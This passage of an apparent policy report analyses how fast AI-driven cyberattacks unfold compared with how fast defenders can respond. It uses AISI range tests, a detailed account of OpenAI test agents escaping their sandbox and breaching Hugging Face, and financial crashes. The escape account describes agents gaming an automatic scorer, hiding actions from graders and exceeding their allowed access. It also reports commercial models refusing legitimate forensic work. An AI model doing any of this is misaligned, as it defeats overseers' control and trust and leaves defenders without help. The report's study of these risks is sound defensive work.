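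Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, and the small network had no cloud services, careless users or forgotten old machines, which give real intruders extra ways in. A bigger network also takes longer to explore, however. AISI describes the results as a floor on what the models can do, and expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide would improve them.

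AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. These safeguards affect who can use the model for an attack, but a defender can infer little from them about how fast the attack would go once somebody got around them.

People spent five months building Zero Energy, as Thesis9 points out. Some news coverage compared that with the model's five hours, but nobody has published a time for human attackers on this network.

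The closest comparison with humans comes from an older range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. AISI did not report how many hours these runs took. The human estimate of 20 hours is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, because Astra's time comes from Zero Energy, a different and much harder network.

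### How quickly the abilities grow

AISI gives models many separate hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The first rate would multiply the horizon by nearly three in a year and the second by nearly six. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures similar horizons for general software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

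A model's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can finish on its own, in terms of how many hours the task would take a person. It doesn't measure the model's speed. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in 20 minutes or in ten hours. A doubling of the horizon every 4.7 months therefore means that agents can do more of an intrusion before they get stuck and need a person, not that attacks take half as long. It can still shorten attacks, because waiting for a person can be the slowest part.

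AISI acknowledges that the estimate is rough. Experts made timed attempts at only a little over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. Only six tasks are longer than about eight hours, and the newest models solve nearly all of those, so the test can no longer measure those models' limits. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over the years, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. An attacker who can pay for that much computing can expect a model to do more than its time horizon suggests.

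Estimates of whether a reserve can be mobilized in time go out of date quickly. If the length of tasks that attacking agents can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about sixfold while a reserve agent spent a year in cold standby.

Open-weight models also catch up with the most capable models quickly. AISI found that, on 70 of its hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. If the same gap applied to whole intrusions, which nobody has shown, an attacker could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by the spring of 2027 and run it without OpenAI's safeguards.

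### How long intruders stay unnoticed

All the times above start with the attacker's first action, but mobilization can't start until somebody notices the intruder. Security firms call this delay dwell time. A short dwell time can mean either that defenders caught the intruder early or that the intruder finished early and left a ransom note.

AI agents are fairly easy to notice at the moment. The NCSC described the attack software now in use as noisy, though it warned that future versions might be built for stealth. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but on evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, they scored 52% and 51%. If speed keeps improving while stealth doesn't, defenders will have less time to respond but will at least know sooner that they need to.

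Nobody has measured how long the best agents would stay hidden from a competent security team. AISI's earlier ranges didn't penalize a model for setting off alerts, and nobody was monitoring Zero Energy. An agent that had to avoid detection might well need longer than 15.4 hours, but the extra time wouldn't help a reserve if nobody noticed the agent until near the end of the attack.

Defenders also need time to remove an intruder after noticing one. MalwareTech describes a process in which one person checks the alert, another declares an incident, managers review it and another department makes the repairs. He says this can take days, and that ransomware often strikes between the declaration and the repairs. If the repairs are incomplete, the next attacker could build on the previous one's progress. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that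 found the progress an earlier attacker, a different model, had made in the same system and used it to save time and money.

### The dispute over "machine speed"

Marcus Hutchins, known as MalwareTech, rejects two claims that security companies often make: that AI lets attackers move at machine speed and that only AI can stop them.

He notes that the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988, and that WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers in 2017, both without AI. Criminals have automated break-in attempts for decades. Attackers still work by hand mostly in the middle of a targeted attack, after they have broken into the first machine and before they control the whole network. He thinks a simple script could handle even that on most networks, and that attackers haven't bothered to write one because they succeed often enough without it.

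In CrowdStrike's chart, average lateral-movement times fell steadily from 2021 to 2025, and the decline began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. CrowdStrike also counted 89% more attacks by groups that use AI, but that increase doesn't show that AI made attacks faster.

His third point is that language models are slow. WannaCry could infect hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. Models produce roughly 30 to 400 tokens a second, so one would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to work through a text as long as his essay.

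Finally, he thought AI was poor value for criminals. The best public result when he wrote was from Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts on a deliberately vulnerable network with no defences. He estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to pay for several human hackers.

Of these points, the one about cost now looks weakest. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time against a harder target, at a median cost of $168, which is about 50 to 250 times less than his estimate. His view that AI only automates well-documented techniques also looks weaker. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

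His claim that attackers were hardly using AI was reasonable at the time, and officials said something similar well into the autumn. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were issuing security updates at record rates in September 2026, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the start of November the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had still not seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software meant for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial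 ones. One such program was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

The same statement supports MalwareTech on other points. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agency was less reassuring a week later, on 1 December, when it responded to the Zero Energy results by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organizations to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

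Zero Energy was not a full test of his advice either, because Credential Guard, a Windows protection that his essay specifically recommends, was off during the runs. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Careful preparation may still stop these agents, but the defenses on Zero Energy, which Thesis9 says follows "many standard defensive practices", were not enough.

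His point about speed holds up best. GPT-6.2 Astra took hours to work through a network that a worm with the right flaw to exploit would cross in seconds, and nobody has shown that AI caused the fall in lateral-movement times. But a slow model can write a program that runs at full speed, and the Astra models did build tools of this kind. A worm written this way would combine the agent's planning with a worm's speed. Even without such a worm, an agent can carry out the middle of an intrusion, which used to need a skilled person's attention, at any hour and in as many copies as someone will pay for. The greater change is therefore in how many attacks one person can run, which the term "machine speed" doesn't describe.

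### One intrusion or a campaign

Scholars of cyber conflict, like military writers, distinguish the speed of a single engagement from the speed of a war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers how AI might affect 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog collected. According to two of these propositions, cyber conflict moves at network speed at the tactical level but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. A tactical action is one intrusion or one exchange between an attacker and a defender. An operation links many such actions into a campaign with a purpose, such as cutting off a region's electricity. A strategic effect is a change in what a government or company can do or is willing to do, and it may never come even if every intrusion succeeds.

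Lohn notes that many scholars consider the effects of cyber attacks so far to be small and reversible, and that their limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine partly supports this view. He adds that this view may undervalue long-running espionage. He also lists the time an attack takes as one of the defenders' advantages. He calls his assessments preliminary and finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence.

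AI agents could narrow the gap between the two speeds. The need for skilled labour has limited how many networks a group could attack at once, but agents can be copied. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November shows this on a small scale. The 12 runs had a median length of 15.4 hours, so some must have overlapped to fit into four days.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of copies matters. Suppose an attacker wants to take over 1,000 networks like Zero Energy, and every run succeeds and lasts exactly 15.4 hours. The defenders have a reserve that takes effect after 72 hours. At $168 a run, the campaign costs $168,000 however the attacker schedules it.

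| Agents running at once | Time to take all 1,000 networks | Networks lost before the reserve takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 days | 40 |
| 100 | 6.4 days | 400 |
| 1,000 | 15.4 hours | 1,000 |

Real networks would vary far more than this, and some attacks would fail. But with 10 or 100 agents, a three-day reserve would arrive too late for the first victims but still save most of the others. With 1,000 agents, the campaign would end as quickly as a single intrusion. A campaign's length therefore depends mostly on how much computing power the attacker can get and how many agents it can run before a model's provider notices.

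Unlike single intrusions, campaigns also give later victims some warning. The first victim usually learns of the attack after it has begun, so its W in the timing condition is negative. But if the first victim raises an alarm on the first day and somebody passes it on, a company that the attacker reaches on the fifth day has four days of warning. The incidents that the NCSC described in November seem to offer such warning. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers tried the internet-facing services of organizations "in quick succession", and that some of the intrusions only left a foothold for a person or an agent to use later. A reserve that arrived before anyone used those footholds could still prevent much of the harm.

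For most purposes, a standby capability has to be fast enough to stop a campaign across many targets, not a single intrusion. One intrusion can be over in minutes, and even on the hardened Zero Energy network the median times were 15.4 hours for one model and 42.6 hours for the other. That leaves little time for people to confirm an alarm, make a decision and start a system that was off, so defences that are already running have to deal with single intrusions. A campaign across hundreds of targets probably takes days or weeks unless the attacker has a great deal of computing power. This range is an estimate, because nobody has yet timed a large campaign by autonomous agents. Detailed timelines of real intrusions, such as the one at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, help to show how far laboratory times apply in practice.

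This reasoning fails for two kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker quietly enters many networks over several months, then does irreversible damage to all of them within the same hour. The second is an attack on a network so important that a single intrusion is a disaster, such as the network of a software supplier whose updates go to thousands of customers, or the control system of a large power grid. A reserve for a network like that would have to be in hot standby inside it before the attack, with permission to act within minutes.

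## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, hour by hour

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. Both companies later published detailed timelines, so this is the one well-documented case where outsiders can time both the attack and the response.

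The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI ran it with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model trained for persistence, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI's request, two independent research organizations, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

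### From entry to administrator control

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face. They took over a program that a customer of another cloud company had left open to the internet, used it as a base, and on Friday morning found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. They got into Hugging Face's systems early Saturday.

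| Time (UTC) | What the agents had achieved | Time since entry |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Made a production server reveal internal data | 0 |
| Saturday, 05:04 | Shared Hugging Face's credentials on their message board | 26 minutes |
| Saturday, 16:07 | Ran a first command on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| Saturday, 22:43 | Gained administrator access to several clusters | 18 hours |
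| Sunday 12 July, 16:18 | Collected database credentials and dozens of keys to outside services | 36 hours |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded private source code | 44 hours |
| Monday, 14:14 | Took the last recovered action | 57.5 hours |

The times for administrator access and the last action come from Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The other times come from OpenAI. The two companies' times sometimes differ by an hour or more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face puts the agents' full control of their outside base at 04:01 on Thursday. OpenAI first confirms this at 11:34.

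OpenAI puts the time from the first command to administrator-level access across multiple clusters (groups of machines managed as one) at under 13 hours. Such access allows a great deal of damage. By Hugging Face's timeline, the credential that gave this access worked after little more than six and a half hours. Both times fall between GPT-6.2 Astra's best and median times on Zero Energy, which is mild evidence that the laboratory times are realistic. The evidence is only mild because Hugging Face faced hundreds of cooperating agents and had made an ordinary mistake that helped them. Years earlier, somebody had given one shared account far more rights than it needed.

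The agents were not especially fast. On Saturday, the busiest day, Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions, or about five a minute from the whole group. A human team could have worked at that rate for an hour, but not for a whole weekend. Most of the actions failed. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* argues that the agents got through because a failure barely set them back and they could try again at once. This fits fairly well with MalwareTech's objection to the phrase "machine speed".

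By Monday the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also opened five customer datasets, which apparently held solutions to the benchmark's challenges. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets and software.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI with catching the intrusion. Several security tools had flagged unusual activity, and a language model that sorts their alerts connected them. But according to Recorded Future, the system did not rate the result as critical enough to wake the response team in time. The attacking agents kept working through Saturday and Sunday, until the team cut their network access on Monday.

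It is unclear when the alert came. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If that is literally true, detection came at around 14:00 on Saturday, before the agents had run any commands on the company's servers. But in the passage of the *Journal*'s article that OODA Loop reproduces, the two days seem to start at the break-in, so the time of detection is still unknown. A weekend alert fits better with the admission that the alert failed to wake anyone. If that is right, detection took hours, and confirmation and decision took most of two days.

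Cleaning up was a much larger job than cutting off access. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rob Lee, a co-author of an industry post-mortem, writes in an article for the security training institute SANS that the agents had scattered benchmark code around the network and that responders couldn't tell it from real malware. Rebuilding was safer than judging each piece of code separately. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replacing the credentials and rebuilding among the measures that worked.

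Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### The models that refused to help

The responders had to work out what the agents had done before they could be sure they had closed every way in. The log held more than 17,000 events, many of them encoded. The team first sent the material to leading commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* had already measured refusals of this kind in an experiment.

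The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. With it, they reconstructed the attack in hours, work that Hugging Face says usually takes days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after decoding the agents' traffic. A company that stopped at the simple search could easily have left some stolen credentials working, which an attacker could have used to get back in.

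Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. They may not have prolonged the attack, since according to the company's disclosure they came during the analysis of the logs, which may not have delayed the decision to cut access. But co-founder Thomas Wolf told the *Journal* that the Chinese model helped to end the attack. If the team needed the analysis before it could act, the refusals may have given the agents extra hours inside the company's systems.

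Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model that runs on their own infrastructure "vetted and ready before an incident". This avoids refusals and keeps the attacker's data, and any credentials in it, on the defender's own systems. Lee gives the same advice and warns that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider does not replace a model the team has already tested. The July incident suggests another reason for independence, because the agents were running inside one of the largest providers of AI models and later broke into parts of its research infrastructure too. A defender whose only reserve model was hosted there would have depended on a company that was itself under attack.

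Hugging Face recommends a modest standby capability. GLM-5.2 read evidence and had no reported control over the network. The responders could use a model they hadn't prepared in the middle of a crisis because a person can check its account of an event before anyone relies on it. If an autonomous defender wrongly disconnects a production cluster, the mistake affects customers before anyone reviews it. Hugging Face's success with GLM-5.2 is therefore good evidence that a team can mobilize an analytical tool quickly, but weak evidence that it could do the same with an autonomous defender.

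### OpenAI's missed signs

OpenAI had far more warning than Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not complete its task without internet access, and tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplies software packages. It failed, but within days agents were leaving notes for each other on that server. On 26 May agents reached the internet through it. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

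On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic knocked the server out late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it, and they opened a security incident at 19:50. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later, but the repair covered only the routes that the responders had found. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

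OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The next alert in its timeline came at 12:03 on 19 July, almost six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, and was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Keeping a reserve defender inside the network it protects carries a similar risk, because an intruder who holds the defender's credentials may be able to blind it or switch it off.

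### The delay in finding the source

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. In its disclosure, the company said it could not tell which model had powered the agents, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data.

The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, more or less by accident. While cleaning up after the previous day's alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) reconstructs this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a talk OpenAI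 gave in August. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the break-in.

The delay did Hugging Face little direct harm, since a company can cut off an intruder without identifying it. It mattered more for stopping the agents at their source. On 11 July OpenAI could have ended the whole attack by shutting down the tests, but nobody at Hugging Face knew whom to call. A shutdown would have been faster and safer than any contest between attacking and defending agents.

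OpenAI took ten days after the alert to shut down the research model completely, even though only a small number of its staff used it. The company reported by 23 July that it had shut down all workloads that used the model's family, and it locked away the model's weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version, which it had identified after the first shutdown and which was still handling a little traffic. An owner who activates a standby AI in an emergency will eventually want to switch it off, and will need a better record of where its copies are running.

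### Whether a reserve defender would have helped

In the timing condition, H depends on which loss at Hugging Face counts as serious. If it is the theft of the first credentials, H was 26 minutes, too short for any reserve that waits for a person. The agents gained administrator control after 18 hours and stole source code after 44. The response took effect at about 57 hours, too late to prevent any of these losses but in time to stop whatever the agents would have tried next.

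If the alert came at around 14:00 on Saturday, the defenders had more than eight hours to prevent administrator control and about a day and a half to protect the source code. A reserve agent in warm standby might well have been running in time if somebody had started it. But a reserve that stays off until a person activates it would probably have made no difference, because the people who would have activated it were presumably the ones the alert failed to wake. If the alert had woken them, they could have cut the attacking agents' access on Saturday with the methods they used on Monday. For this attack, a better alarm would have provided most of the benefit of a reserve at much less risk.

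An agent in hot standby with permission to act alone might have done better, because it could have isolated one server or cancelled one credential on Saturday while everyone slept. The attacking agents had to move from server to server and from credential to credential, so a few well-placed interruptions might have kept them from gaining administrator control. Recorded Future, which sells products for this purpose, recommends a similar approach, with automatic action limited to steps that are easy to reverse. It concedes that nobody can guarantee its products would have prevented the breach.

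Hugging Face's system rated the alert too low to page anyone, and a defending agent that relied on the same rating might have stayed idle too. The owner could set a lower threshold for the agent than for the pager, but would then get more false alarms. Recorded Future points out that a defender that blocks the wrong thing disrupts the business it is protecting, whereas an attacking system can fail thousands of times without harming itself. The lower threshold therefore makes sense only if each automatic action does little harm when it is mistaken.

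The long delay at Hugging Face seems to have come before anybody had a proposal to approve. In general, approval steps do often slow defenders down, as a commentary in CyberScoop argues in describing a breach as a race.

OpenAI's case is in a way more discouraging, because the company could easily have met the condition. Its staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks, two weeks and five days before the break-in at Hugging Face. On both 5 July and 19 July, they acted about five and a half hours after judging a problem to be serious. OpenAI failed to meet the condition because the staff who saw the earlier signs did not treat them as a reason to stop the tests. A reserve agent would have added little, since the right response was to switch off the company's own test.

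OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning exactly what to look for. The alert of 27 June did reach the right people, but they let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes.

### An attacker that did not want to destroy

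The agents were trying to do well in a test, not to damage Hugging Face. The company's engineer Adrien Carreira told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud services, they ran it as a simulation that changed nothing. METR and Redwood Research read the agents' recorded reasoning, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept those answers. Hugging Face had first concluded that the agents came to steal the solutions.

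This makes the response look better than it was. The agents had administrator access for about 39 hours, from late Saturday until Monday afternoon. An attacker who wanted to wipe the company's systems could probably have wiped much of them in that time. Against such an attacker, a response after 57 hours would have come more than a day too late.

The intrusion might also have been harder to reconstruct. Much of the evidence came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from their outside base during its counter-intervention. A criminal group would presumably have taken more care to delete those logs. The agents tried to hide some of their actions, but OpenAI found that they were trying to deceive the test's automatic graders and made little effort to deceive people.

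In other respects the attack was stronger than most companies could have expected to face in July 2026. OpenAI supplied the computing power, removed the safeguards and used a model it never meant to release. Criminals could not easily have matched that, though publicly available models have improved considerably since. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with its own AI hardware and staff who could set up an open-weight model during an emergency. Doing the same would have been much harder for a hospital or a small manufacturer.

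The escape was one of several similar incidents. In the weeks after it, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. But the detailed times come from this one incident, and mostly from OpenAI and Hugging Face themselves. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. No outside forensic team had confirmed Hugging Face's timeline when the company published it.

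The response was also easier because there was a single main victim. Hugging Face could have its own staff work around the clock and bring in outside forensic specialists. In a campaign against hundreds of companies, those specialists would soon be busy elsewhere, and many victims would have to investigate with the people and models they already had.

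## How fast attacks unfold in markets and in public debate

The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed 18 hours to gain administrator control. A stock market can lose almost a tenth of its value in ten minutes, as one did long before AI agents existed. Public opinion usually shifts over months or years, though a single false report can start a panic before anyone has checked it. The timing condition, M − W < H, therefore has to be worked out separately for each case. In some cases, a device much simpler than a standby AI already provides protection.

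### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 9% in about ten minutes and then quickly recovered, as TD Ameritrade recounts. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs this "flash crash". An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

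Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a program like this does little harm on a normal day. That afternoon, many of the buyers were high-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second. They passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster while the price was falling.

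The last drop before the recovery took about half a second. In testimony to the US Senate, Duffy (2010), who headed the exchange operator CME Group, described a fall of 12.75 points (a little over 1%) on the sale of just 1,100 contracts. At 2:45:28 New York time, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave buyers time to return, and the futures price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

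The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and traders made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 stocks and funds, at prices that differed by at least 60% from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but few victims of a computer intrusion can undo the damage in this way.

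The large sale seems to have been a legitimate firm's clumsy decision, but manipulation may have contributed to the crash. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. Regardless, an attacker doesn't need to control much of the market to start a cascade, because other firms' software supplies most of the selling.

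### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

An accident nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. The SEC (2013) traced it to a function in the company's order-routing software that Knight no longer used but had never removed. A code change in 2005 had left the function defective. After Knight installed new code incorrectly in late July, some customer orders triggered the old function. The router could then no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

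In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's router sent over 4 million orders, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. That averages about $10 million a minute, although the company learned the total only after it had got rid of the unwanted shares.

Knight had some warning. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In the timing condition, W was positive but went unused, as it did at OpenAI before the July intrusion. Once trading began, staff hurried to fix the problem and made it worse. According to the SEC's formal order, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the defective function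 on those servers too.

A standby AI would have been poorly suited to this failure. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking both a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it and an automatic limit to stop the firm from exceeding its capital thresholds. Either check takes a few lines of ordinary software that runs all the time, and millions of orders going out against a couple of hundred coming in is easy to detect. An agent that someone had to activate, brief and trust with the order system would probably have started work after most of the loss, and the hurried repair shows that an untested intervention can make things worse.

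### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

A bank run is slower than a flash crash and harder to reverse. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and planned to raise new capital. According to *Bank Oversight* (Barr, 2023), testimony by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, most of the bank's deposits came from technology companies and venture capital firms that knew one another, and talk of a run spread on social media. On Thursday, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. By Friday morning, they had asked for another $100 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023). The bank didn't have the cash or collateral to pay, and regulators closed it that day.

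The government's main response came on Sunday 12 March, when the Treasury secretary approved exceptions that allowed a guarantee of all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed after a run. The Federal Reserve set up a new lending programme for other banks. The guarantee came four days after Wednesday's announcement, but the run took less than 24 hours. The response was too late to save either bank, but it protected their depositors and seems to have kept the panic from spreading much further that week.

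No one has reported that AI took part in this run. Depositors moved billions with phones and online banking. A faster defender would not have saved the bank, because the bank lacked money. Only a few officials could commit public money on that scale, and the law required the Treasury secretary to have recommendations from two separate boards first.

Supervisors also had more than a year of strategic warning. They issued six findings about how the bank managed its cash at the end of 2021, lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022 and criticized its handling of interest rates that November. By the time it failed, it had 31 unaddressed citations, triple the number at comparable banks. A senior Fed official told Insurance Journal that requiring remedies soon after such findings would be an especially effective change. This is perhaps the clearest case of a response that failed despite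 long warning, but it is only loosely comparable because the supervisors were warning about a weakness, and nobody could have known which day depositors would notice it.

### How trading halts stop the clock

After the flash crash, CME Group urged regulators to introduce pauses and price limits across all share markets. The United States now has trading halts at two levels. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors, gives the rules.

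| Halt | What triggers it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | It falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | It falls 20% at any time of the trading day | The rest of the day |
| Single stock | The price reaches the edge of its permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |

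For a single stock, the band is based on the average price over the previous five minutes. Its limits are 5% above and below that average for some shares and wider for others. For many shares, the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* adds that the stock's main exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, and that every other market, including off-exchange dealers, has to observe the pause. That requirement closes the gap exposed in 2010, when the futures market paused and the share markets did not. The market-wide halts were triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States.

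Most defences in this report try to shorten mobilization time, M, but a trading halt lengthens the time to serious harm, H, by stopping the activity that does the damage. Suppose a manipulated crash would do most of its harm in 10 minutes and the reserve needs three hours to mobilize. A 15-minute halt raises H to 25 minutes, still far too short. A level 3 halt would give the reserve plenty of time, because it lasts at least until the next morning's opening, 17 and a half hours after the normal close.

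By then, however, people may not need the reserve. A halt gives human traders time to find out whether anything is wrong, and if nothing is, they have a good reason to buy. Halts require no advanced technology, and they have major advantages over an autonomous defender. Exchanges set the thresholds in advance, so nobody has to make a decision on the day. A halt can't pursue a goal of its own or misread an instruction, and a false alarm stops trading for only a few minutes.

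Halts don't remove the reason for selling, though, and traders who see prices nearing the threshold for a halt may rush to sell first. While a stock exchange is halted, a bank's software can still call in loans or pull the bank's money out of other markets. Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that circuit breakers can suspend trading, but nobody can simply turn off the AI systems behind it.

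### Where trading and payments never stop

The single-stock pauses apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on exchanges in many countries, and no trading halt applies to all of them. An exchange can suspend its own trading, but customers elsewhere go on selling. On Friday 10 October 2025, after the US stock market had closed for the weekend, President Trump announced new tariffs on China. Within a day, crypto exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders held with borrowed money, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Each forced sale pushed prices down and triggered more forced sales, much as in 2010, but there was no market-wide halt to interrupt them.

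Payments can be even harder to undo. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 orders to move nearly $1 billion out of its account in New York. The weekend was beginning in Bangladesh, so few people were at work to notice. Banks blocked most of the orders, but the thieves got away with $81 million. The delays that saved the rest of the money are becoming rarer as more countries adopt instant payments, which settle within seconds at any hour.

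Central banks use payment systems to send emergency money to other banks, as Danielsson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides. An attacker who disables these systems therefore also blocks that money.

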